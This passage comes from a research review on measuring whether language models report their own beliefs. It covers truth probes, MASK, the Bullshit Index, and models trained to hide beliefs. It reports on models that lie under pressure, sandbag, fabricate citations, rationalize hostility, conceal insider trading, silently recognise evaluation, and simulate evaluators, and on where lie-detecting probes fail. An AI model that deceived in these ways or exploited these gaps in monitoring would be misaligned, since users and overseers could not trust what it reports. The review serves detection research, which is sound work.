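| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Strongest estimated effect on the margin | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Largest actual contribution to the reading | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features most closely aligned with the probe changed its output far more than they changed the model's answers. But alignment doesn't account for how active a feature is. The features that contributed most to the probe's output in practice also changed the most answers. So this probe does detect something the model uses, but its weights alone are a poor way to identify what that is.

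The size of the gap also depends on the test. With 54 features, removing those that ranked high on both lists changed 27% of answers, while removing those that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%.

None of this made the model more honest. In a run with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Before the change, the model had answered "True" 710 times, although only about half the statements should have been true, since they came in plain and negated versions. Much of its apparent deception may therefore have been a preference for the word "True". The experiment covers one model, and its main results come from one layer.

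Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how a probe can read a property accurately from directions that the model ignores. They study regression probes, which predict a number. If the hidden states vary along a set of uncorrelated directions, the weight that the probe gives to one of them is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get a large weight from a tiny chance covariance.

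Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a variance of 1. An unrelated direction with a variance of 0.0001 typically has a covariance of about 0.0001 with the target by chance, which gives it a weight of about 1.1. A useful direction with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 gets a weight of only 0.25. With $\lambda$ at 10,000, the unrelated weight drops to about 0.0001, while the useful one drops only to 0.19.

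Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. For example, they took the value along a probe's direction for someone born in the 1980s and copied it into the hidden state for someone born in the 1920s. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s.

| Direction | Error in reading birth years, same data | Error in the predicted decade after copying |
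|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with the best penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained to change the prediction | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The probe without a penalty read the birth years best, but copying along its direction gave 13.7, the same as leaving the model alone. Testing on new data would have revealed the problem, since that probe's reading error rose to 0.38, against 0.28 for the penalized one. But such a test did not reveal the problem in a small transformer trained on an artificial random process, where the probe without a penalty read held-out examples about ten times more accurately than the penalized one and still had almost no effect on the output.

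Most truth probes sort sentences into two classes instead of predicting a number, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. The warning about evidence still applies, because a probe's high accuracy on new sentences doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

### Reading one model's knowledge from another

Some probes predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. They may be detecting something about the model, or only how hard the question is. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations in *Masked by Consensus* by giving the probe another model's hidden states. If Llama's hidden states predict Gemma's mistakes as well as Gemma's own do, the probe doesn't need information specific to Gemma.

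The study used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. The probes read only the question, before the model had answered. On the full test sets, probes on a model's own hidden states generally did no better than the best alternative from another model. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe that estimated Llama's chance of success would usually be right about Gemma's too.

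The researchers therefore looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because the probes could then have succeeded by inverting the other model's result. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5%, which appeared in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They had no advantage on mathematics.

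So hidden states do contain some private information about factual knowledge, but it contributes little to these probes' accuracy. Ashuach and colleagues studied predictions of correctness, which bear more on confidence than on which answer the model believes. Still, if a decoding rule hedged according to such a probe, its hedges might mostly reflect how hard a question is for models in general. Those hedges would be useful to a reader, but they wouldn't describe this model's own state.

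### A model trained to rationalize

Many probes for deception rely on a conflict between what a model represents and what it says. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, asked what happens when training removes that conflict. He trained two versions of a small model to be hostile when users raised one topic. One version learned only the hostile reply, while the other first wrote a justification that presented the hostility as protecting the user. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of the relevant questions.

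In the middle layers of Mistral-7B, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the openly hostile version 96% of the time and the rationalizing version 21% of the time. It also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, so it was noisy. A second probe, which read the hidden state after the models had written their own text, flagged the hostile version 100% of the time and the rationalizing version 0% of the time.

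One of Haralambiev's controls casts doubt on his conclusion that the second model had come to believe its justification. When he replaced the model's justification with a handwritten one that made the same argument, the probe flagged it every time. A probe that measures belief should not depend so heavily on phrasing, so this one may have responded to the particular words the model had learned to write.

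The general problem remains even if this experiment doesn't demonstrate it. A model that sincerely held a harmful or false view would be honest when it expressed that view, and the readings from a probe that measured belief perfectly would match its answers.

### Translating hidden states into text

A probe can detect only the property its training examples were labeled for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents an alternative that needs no labels. One copy of a language model turns a hidden state into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the original hidden state.

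In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model thought it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers supported such findings with other methods. With a labelled probe, they would have found this only if they had thought to look for it.

However, the descriptions are not a direct record of what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. A description might contain a plausible but false detail and still lead to a good reconstruction. Because a language model writes the descriptions, some of their content could also reflect that model's habits.

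Anthropic now puts more weight on such methods. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes inspecting hidden states more urgent. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but according to Lindsey these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can suggest what a model believes and help check a probe, but they aren't a settled standard for judging decoding rules.

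### What a match is worth

How much a match between output and probe reveals depends on how the probe goes wrong. Take a set of yes-or-no questions. Let $h$ be the share of answers that report the model's belief, and let $r$ be the share of beliefs that the probe reads correctly. If the probe's errors are unrelated to whether the answers are honest, the measured agreement is

$$H = rh + (1-r)(1-h)$$

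because the output and the probe also agree when both depart from the belief. If a decoding rule raises $h$ by $\Delta h$, the measured agreement rises by $(2r-1)\Delta h$. With a probe that is right 90% of the time, a real gain of 10 points shows up as 8. Random errors by the probe therefore hide part of an improvement, but on average they don't create one.

If a probe's errors follow a pattern, a decoding rule can seem to make a model more honest while making it less honest. Suppose a model reports its belief on all 100 questions, but the probe measures plausibility, and the more plausible answer matches the belief on only 80 of them. The model's answers then agree with the probe 80% of the time. A decoding rule that always chose the more plausible answer would raise agreement to 100% but lower the share of honest answers from 100% to 80%. Contrastive rules and truth probes could share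 this kind of bias, since both may respond to how likely a sentence sounds.

The negative results are harder to attribute to flaws in the probes. DoLa lowered agreement between the model's answers and a knowledge probe on most benchmarks. On questions with two options, honesty could have increased despite this drop only if the probe made more errors on the answers that lost agreement than on those that gained it. The failure of visual contrastive decoding is also informative, because the presence probe distinguished many false answers from correct ones.

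A rise in agreement between the probe and the model's answers is better evidence of honesty if the probe handles negation, ignores irrelevant text, and reads a direction whose removal changes the model's answers. The probe must also be reliable on the questions where it disagrees with the model, because a rule can raise agreement only there. The probe for the 4B model's logic answers was highly accurate overall, but it was wrong in more than a third of its disagreements with the model.

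## Tests that separate honest reporting from a change of tone

Besides using a probe, researchers can estimate what a model believes by asking it when it has no reason to mislead, reading the probability it gives to an answer, or training a belief into it and checking that the belief affects other tasks. Three recent tests use these methods and compare the estimated belief with what the model says. They were designed for other purposes, but they provide most of what researchers would need to test a decoding rule fairly.

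### MASK

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model contradicts its own belief under pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a blank to fill in, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was {value}". A pressure prompt gives the model an incentive to assert something false, for instance in a press statement. Neutral prompts ask about the same proposition directly. The pressure prompts never claim that there is new evidence, because that could change the model's belief instead of pressuring the model to contradict it.

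The researchers ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. A judge model identifies the value each reply asserts, and a program compares the values. When the researchers replaced the judge model's labels with their own on 150 examples, the final verdict was the same in 86.4% of cases.

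Of the 30 models tested on the benchmark, most lied in more than a third of the examples. GPT-4o also tended to admit when it had lied. When it was then taken out of its assigned role and asked about its previous answer, its admissions and denials matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time.

The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so evasions and examples where the model has no consistent belief count as fully honest. The table shows the published percentages for five models. The last column, calculated from these percentages, covers only the examples where the model either stated its belief or contradicted it.

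| Model | Belief stated | Belief contradicted | Evaded, or no belief | Honesty score | Honest share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 51 |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.5 | 21.5 | 51.0 | 78.5 | 56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 | 33 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 18 |

The smallest model has the best score, although it stated its belief least often. This also affects the finding that models trained with more computing power are less honest (a rank correlation of −0.60). The correlation weakened when Ren and colleagues left out the examples where a model had no belief.

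### Two rules with the same score

The same problem would arise with decoding rules. In an invented case, a model answers 100 pressure prompts under greedy decoding and under two other rules:

| Decoding | Belief stated | Belief contradicted | Evaded | MASK score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 60 | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| Rule A | 60 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Rule B | 85 | 10 | 5 | 90 |

Both rules remove 20 contradictions, but only rule B makes the model report more of what it believes than it does under greedy decoding. Rule A replaces the contradictions with evasions.

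A reader of the LessWrong post announcing *The MASK Benchmark* proposed ignoring evasions and scoring the share of clear answers that were honest. Rule A would get 86% and rule B 89%. But a rule that led the model to state its belief on 9 questions, contradict it on 1 and evade 90 would get 90%, so this ratio can't replace the three separate counts either. One of the benchmark's designers replied that they record lies of omission as evasions, even though omissions can mislead a user too.

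Results from other methods show that a low lie rate can have causes other than honesty. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports low lie rates on MASK questions for one retrained version of the reasoning model QwQ, but warns that these rates do not reflect honesty. The model never finished its reasoning in 32% of the pressure tests, and about 10% of its replies answered a question it had made up.

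*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three steering methods raised Llama-3.3-70B's MASK honesty from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The paper describes this figure as the fraction of honest answers, but the starting 53.6% probably includes evasions, because Ren and colleagues found that the same model stated its belief in only 24.7% of examples and avoided lying in 55.1%. Some of the gain could therefore be evasion too. The same applies to the gains from Ren and colleagues' own interventions. Asking for honesty in the system prompt raised the score by 12.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for the 13B version, and training the models towards more honest hidden states raised it by 6.6 and 13.1 points.

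MASK also has a stricter measure that depends directly on the decoding rule. It samples ten replies to each pressure prompt and counts a lie if any reply contradicts the model's belief. This raises GPT-4o's lie rate from 44.5% to 63.0%. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of lying on every prompt. Under ordinary sampling, it would lie at least once in ten replies on 89% of the prompts. Greedy decoding would reduce that to zero, because it would give the honest reply every time. Users would get fewer lies, but any rule that removes randomness would produce the same improvement.

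### MASK scores in 2026

Newer models contradict themselves much less often on this benchmark. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model had a MASK honesty rate of 95.4%, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* from August 2026 gives a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* recounts that a year earlier the company had reported 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1, above its own limit of 50%. The company has since changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall reflects more honest models.

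The prompts are also getting old. Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark, lists seven models that the contributors wrote their prompts against, the newest from 2024. At a dishonesty rate of 1.9%, a set of 1,000 examples contains only about 19 contradictions for a decoding rule to correct. A useful trial would need to put stronger pressure on a current model, or use a model that researchers have deliberately trained to hide something.

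### The Bullshit Index

*Machine Bullshit* measures whether a model's claims depend on its beliefs at all. For each statement, the researchers estimate the belief $p$ from the probability of the model's first answer token when they ask about the statement as a multiple-choice question. The claim $y$ is 1 if the model asserts the statement in its normal reply and 0 if it denies it. The index is

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

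where $r$ is the correlation between the two. A value near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs. A consistent liar would have a correlation near −1 and therefore an index near 0, so the sign of $r$ has to accompany the index.

The main experiment uses a shopping assistant with private information about products. A customer asks for a feature, and the assistant's information shows that the cheapest product has it, lacks it, or leaves the matter open. The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of training that rewards replies people rate highly. The index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355. These are the percentages of replies in which Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature:

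| The assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Not stated | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The researchers conclude that the model has become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it, but a general push towards "yes" could explain much of the change. If the margins followed a logistic distribution, a constant shift would raise the log-odds of all three percentages by roughly the same amount. They rise by about 1.8, 3.0 and 2.8. The distance between "has" and "lacks" also shrinks, from 4.0 to 3.0, so the model's claims separate the two cases somewhat less well. Researchers could find out how much of the damage is a shift by subtracting a constant from the trained model's margins and measuring the index again.

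The index can't make this distinction by itself. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it asserts every statement whose belief exceeds a threshold $t$. If $q$ is the share of statements it asserts, the correlation works out as

$$r = \sqrt{3\,q(1-q)}.$$

With a threshold of 0.5, $q$ is 0.5 and the index is 0.13. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises $q$ to 0.9 and the index to 0.48, although the belief still determines every claim. This increase in the index is larger than the one from preference training. A decoding rule that raised the threshold back to 0.5 would lower the index without making the claims follow the model's beliefs more closely.

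The index is also unreliable when a model's beliefs hardly vary. The researchers report values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a separate set of scenarios, and interpret them as signs of substantial indifference to truth. But they kept only scenarios in which the assistant had been told about a drawback, so its beliefs about the drawbacks may have been nearly identical. In that case, an honest model would also have a low correlation and therefore a high index. The published correlation of −0.48 for GPT-4o-mini also doesn't match its index. An index of 0.952 requires a correlation with an absolute value of about 0.048, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

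### Models trained to hide a belief

A third approach is to create the hidden belief through training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or learned the reply as a reflex. They examined seven existing families of models trained to conceal something and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were meant to hide.

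The researchers then trained 13 models from two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. Some believe that the user is female, or male, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly on mathematics questions in English, make up citations in answers about AI safety, or dodge requests such as meat recipes. Each model mentions its hidden belief in its written reasoning but denies it in its answer. The researchers removed every test conversation whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

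Because the training data included such reasoning, they also looked for the belief in unfamiliar tasks. One task asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models based on Qwen 3.5 used the expected gender in 60% of such tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. A belief won't affect every task where it could, so these figures are good evidence that training taught the models more than a fixed denial.

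The researchers used the models to evaluate lie detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements with honest or deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
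| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A judge model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected conversations whose reasoning revealed the belief. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may help as one tool among several. A probe that works when a prompt tells the model to lie may therefore be a poor standard for testing decoding rules on a model that learned to lie in training.

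The trained models offer a better standard, because their makers know what each model is hiding. The gender models are tested on 78 questions about the user's gender and, as a control, 80 about things they have no information on, such as the user's age or hair colour. A rule that only pushed answers towards "yes" would produce true claims to know the user's gender, but also false claims to know their hair colour. A rule that made the model more honest would change only the answers about gender. However, the model's reasoning contains the belief in plain words, so a rule that favoured words already in the text could succeed by copying them.

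Some models hide knowledge even though researchers didn't train them to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answer correctly. The researchers wrote 90 questions with more than 1,500 associated facts and recorded whether a reply mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact, so the results show evasion. The facts come from an uncensored model, so a censored model may omit a fact because it never learned it.

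### Decoding rules on tests of this kind

No published study appears to have tested DoLa, contrastive decoding or a threshold correction on MASK, with the Bullshit Index, or on the belief-verified models. Park and colleagues' comparison of DoLa with a knowledge probe is closest in purpose, but their multiple-choice questions put no pressure on the model and gave it no way to evade.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) provides limited evidence about temperature. It asks models whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts, then asks a simpler question about the same case and checks whether the answers contradict each other. Its two deception scores stayed largely the same for OpenAI models at temperatures from 0 to 1. This is consistent with the models giving one answer to each question a much higher probability than the others, in which case temperature would hardly affect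 the results. The finding provides little evidence about contrastive rules, which can change which answer scores highest.

*Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) compares decoding rules with what it calls the model's belief, though on a different subject. It studies diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in any order, and measures how often they make a person in the text female. A graph of that rate against the model's own probabilities has a slope of 1 if the results follow those probabilities. A sampler that checks each proposed word before deciding whether to keep it had a slope above 1.4 at every temperature tested, which means it exaggerated the model's leanings. Another rule drew the decisive word from the unaltered probabilities and stayed faithful to them throughout.

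Faithfulness in this sense differs from honesty, if honesty means stating the model's best guess. On the Neptune question, a faithful sampler would contradict that guess in 20% of runs.

### A test for a decoding rule

The pieces above fit together into a test with five steps.

1. Fix the belief estimate before applying the rule. Ask each question neutrally, in several wordings and with ordinary sampling, and record the most common answer and its share. Where possible, check the answer against a probe or a task that depends on the belief. Leave out questions without a clear favourite, and use the same record for every rule.
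2. Ask the question under pressure with each rule. Strip the hedges, so that "probably 1845" counts as 1845, and have a judge who doesn't know which rule produced the reply mark the belief as stated, contradicted or evaded.
3. Score the questions where the model's belief is false separately from the rest.
4. Go back to the hedges and measure whether they are stronger where the recorded confidence is lower.
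5. Repeat the test with greedy decoding, a constant shift, random noise and a rule that only refuses.

If the model reasons before it answers, the first step must also hold the reasoning constant, so that every rule starts from the same text. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found in *Think Before You Lie* that reasoning made several families of models more honest in moral dilemmas where honesty had a downside. The content of the reasoning often predicted the final choice poorly, and they attribute part of the effect to the act of generating text.

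The unlearning study compared each retrained model's answers under pressure with the same model's neutral answers. This is reasonable for training, which can change a model's beliefs. It would be a mistake for a decoding rule, because a rule that distorted the neutral and pressured answers in the same way would look honest.

The second step should compare rules question by question. If a rule corrects 30 contradictions and creates 20, the net gain is 10, but its standard error is about 7 (the square root of 50), so chance could easily explain it. A random sample of the changed replies also needs checking by hand, because verdicts based on Ren and colleagues' judge differed from human labels in about one example in seven.

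Questions on which the model holds a false belief can show whether a decoding rule brings out what the model believes or what is correct. Suppose the model holds a true belief on 80 questions and a false one on 20. Rules C and D each get it to state 72 of the true beliefs, so those 80 questions can't distinguish them. On the other 20, rule C gets the model to state its false belief 18 times, while rule D gets it to give the correct answer 14 times. Rule D is therefore more accurate, with 86 correct answers against at most 74 for rule C, but rule C is more honest, with 90 beliefs stated against at most 78 for rule D. On a yes-or-no question, contradicting a false belief always gives the correct answer, so it makes the model less honest and more accurate.

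Questions that separate honesty from truthfulness may be hard to find for the best models. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, an agent with enough capability and information is honest exactly when it is truthful, because its best guesses are always correct. Researchers would need to ask about obscure facts, or about beliefs they had trained into the model.

Uniform hedging can score well on cMFG, so researchers should also shuffle a rule's hedges among its answers and check that faithfulness falls.

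The constant shift and the noise work as in the vision experiments, but researchers should fit the constant on separate questions. The refusal-only baseline takes the greedy answers and withholds some until it evades as often as the rule under test. In the earlier example, withholding 20 greedy answers at random would leave about 47 beliefs stated and 23 contradicted, for a MASK score of 77. Rule A scored 90 with the same number of evasions, so it withheld contradictions more often than random selection would. A harder baseline withholds the answers in which the model has least confidence. If that does as well as rule A, an ordinary confidence threshold could replace the rule.

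### What each explanation predicts

The table compares each possible effect with greedy decoding. A real rule may combine several of them.

| Effect of the rule | Change in answers under pressure | Where the belief is false | Hedges | Baseline that does as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports beliefs | More stated, fewer contradicted | More false beliefs stated | No change needed | None |
| Favours correct facts | More true beliefs stated | Correct answers replace beliefs | No change needed | None |
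| Shifts a threshold | One answer gains on every kind of question | Depends on which answer gains | No change needed | Constant shift |
| Refuses more | Fewer contradicted, more evaded, no more stated | More evaded | No change needed | Refusal only |
| Hedges everything | None | None | Stronger, but unrelated to confidence | Constant bonus for hedges |
| Hedges by confidence | None | None | Stronger where confidence is lower | None |
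| Reduces randomness | None, though better than sampling | None | None | Greedy decoding |

The third step is essential because the first two rows differ only where the belief is false. If a constant shift gets the model to state as many of its beliefs as the rule does, the gain in honesty is real, but the rule isn't needed to produce it.

The table has no separate row for random noise. A decoding rule should outperform random noise of the same size if it reports the model's beliefs, but not if it works only through its plausibility constraint.

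### Asking for a belief also uses a decoding rule

The neutral answer in the first step also comes from a decoding rule, so the test may be comparing one rule with another. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by reading the model's scores directly. Shkolnikov uses the term "selection misattribution" for treating a sampled answer as the model's preference when the model gave a different answer a higher score. In one experiment, GPT-4 played a stock trader who acted on an insider tip and then concealed it from a manager. Shkolnikov notes that the researchers used a temperature of 0.9, so a concealing reply doesn't by itself show that the model preferred concealment.

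For a one-word answer, researchers can record the probabilities without choosing a token. Longer answers require sampling, but the set of samples approximates the model's distribution better than a single reply does. Researchers compare every decoding rule with the same estimate, so the choice of estimation method affects all the rules alike, except on near-ties, which the first step leaves out.

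A model can give a distorted answer even to a neutral question. A censored model, for example, may repeat the official account of Tiananmen Square every time it is asked. MASK would record that account as the model's belief, so a decoding rule that brought out suppressed knowledge would seem to make the model lie. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained deny their beliefs when asked directly, so neutral questions would not reveal those beliefs either. The French translation avoids this problem because the model has to use the belief without being asked about it.

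Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that showing a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test models whose lies they can detect in some setting. The beliefs of their 13 models appear in written reasoning, and a model whose belief never appeared there might respond differently to the same decoding rule. Agreement between several kinds of evidence makes the estimate more reliable, but it can't rule out a belief that none of them reveals.

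### Limits on what training labels can select

Friedl and colleagues prove a more general limit. They compare an honest agent with an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer its evaluator would judge to be true. In one of their examples, a system learns from a human engineer's labels to classify code as correct or incorrect. The engineer is right about ordinary code, so the two agents behave identically on it. But when code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest agent reports the flaw and the simulator calls the code correct.

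They prove two results about training on such feedback:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent is the simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator, provided that the training method has no preference between agents that do equally well.

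These theorems concern training, so they don't cover a decoding rule with no fitted settings. But researchers fit some settings, such as DoLa's group of layers and the threshold of Villuri and colleagues, to labelled answers. Choosing the setting that gets the most answers marked correct raises the same problem on a small scale. If the labels are right on all the tuning questions, researchers can't use them to tell whether a setting makes the model state its beliefs or whatever people would accept.

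The second theorem shows only that training may produce the wrong agent. It applies only when training relies solely on the agent's behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that feedback based on a model's internal workings might help. Their proofs also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which may not hold for very advanced systems.

The five-step test can reduce the ambiguity by including questions on which the model's belief, the truth and the evaluator's opinion all differ. On the Neptune question, suppose the evaluator thinks the year was 1851. A rule that moves the answer to 1845 favours the model's belief, one that moves it to 1846 favours the truth, and one that moves it to 1851 favours the evaluator's opinion. Researchers can write such questions only where they know more than the evaluator does. For questions nobody can check,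 they would have to assume the rule behaves as it did on the questions they could check.
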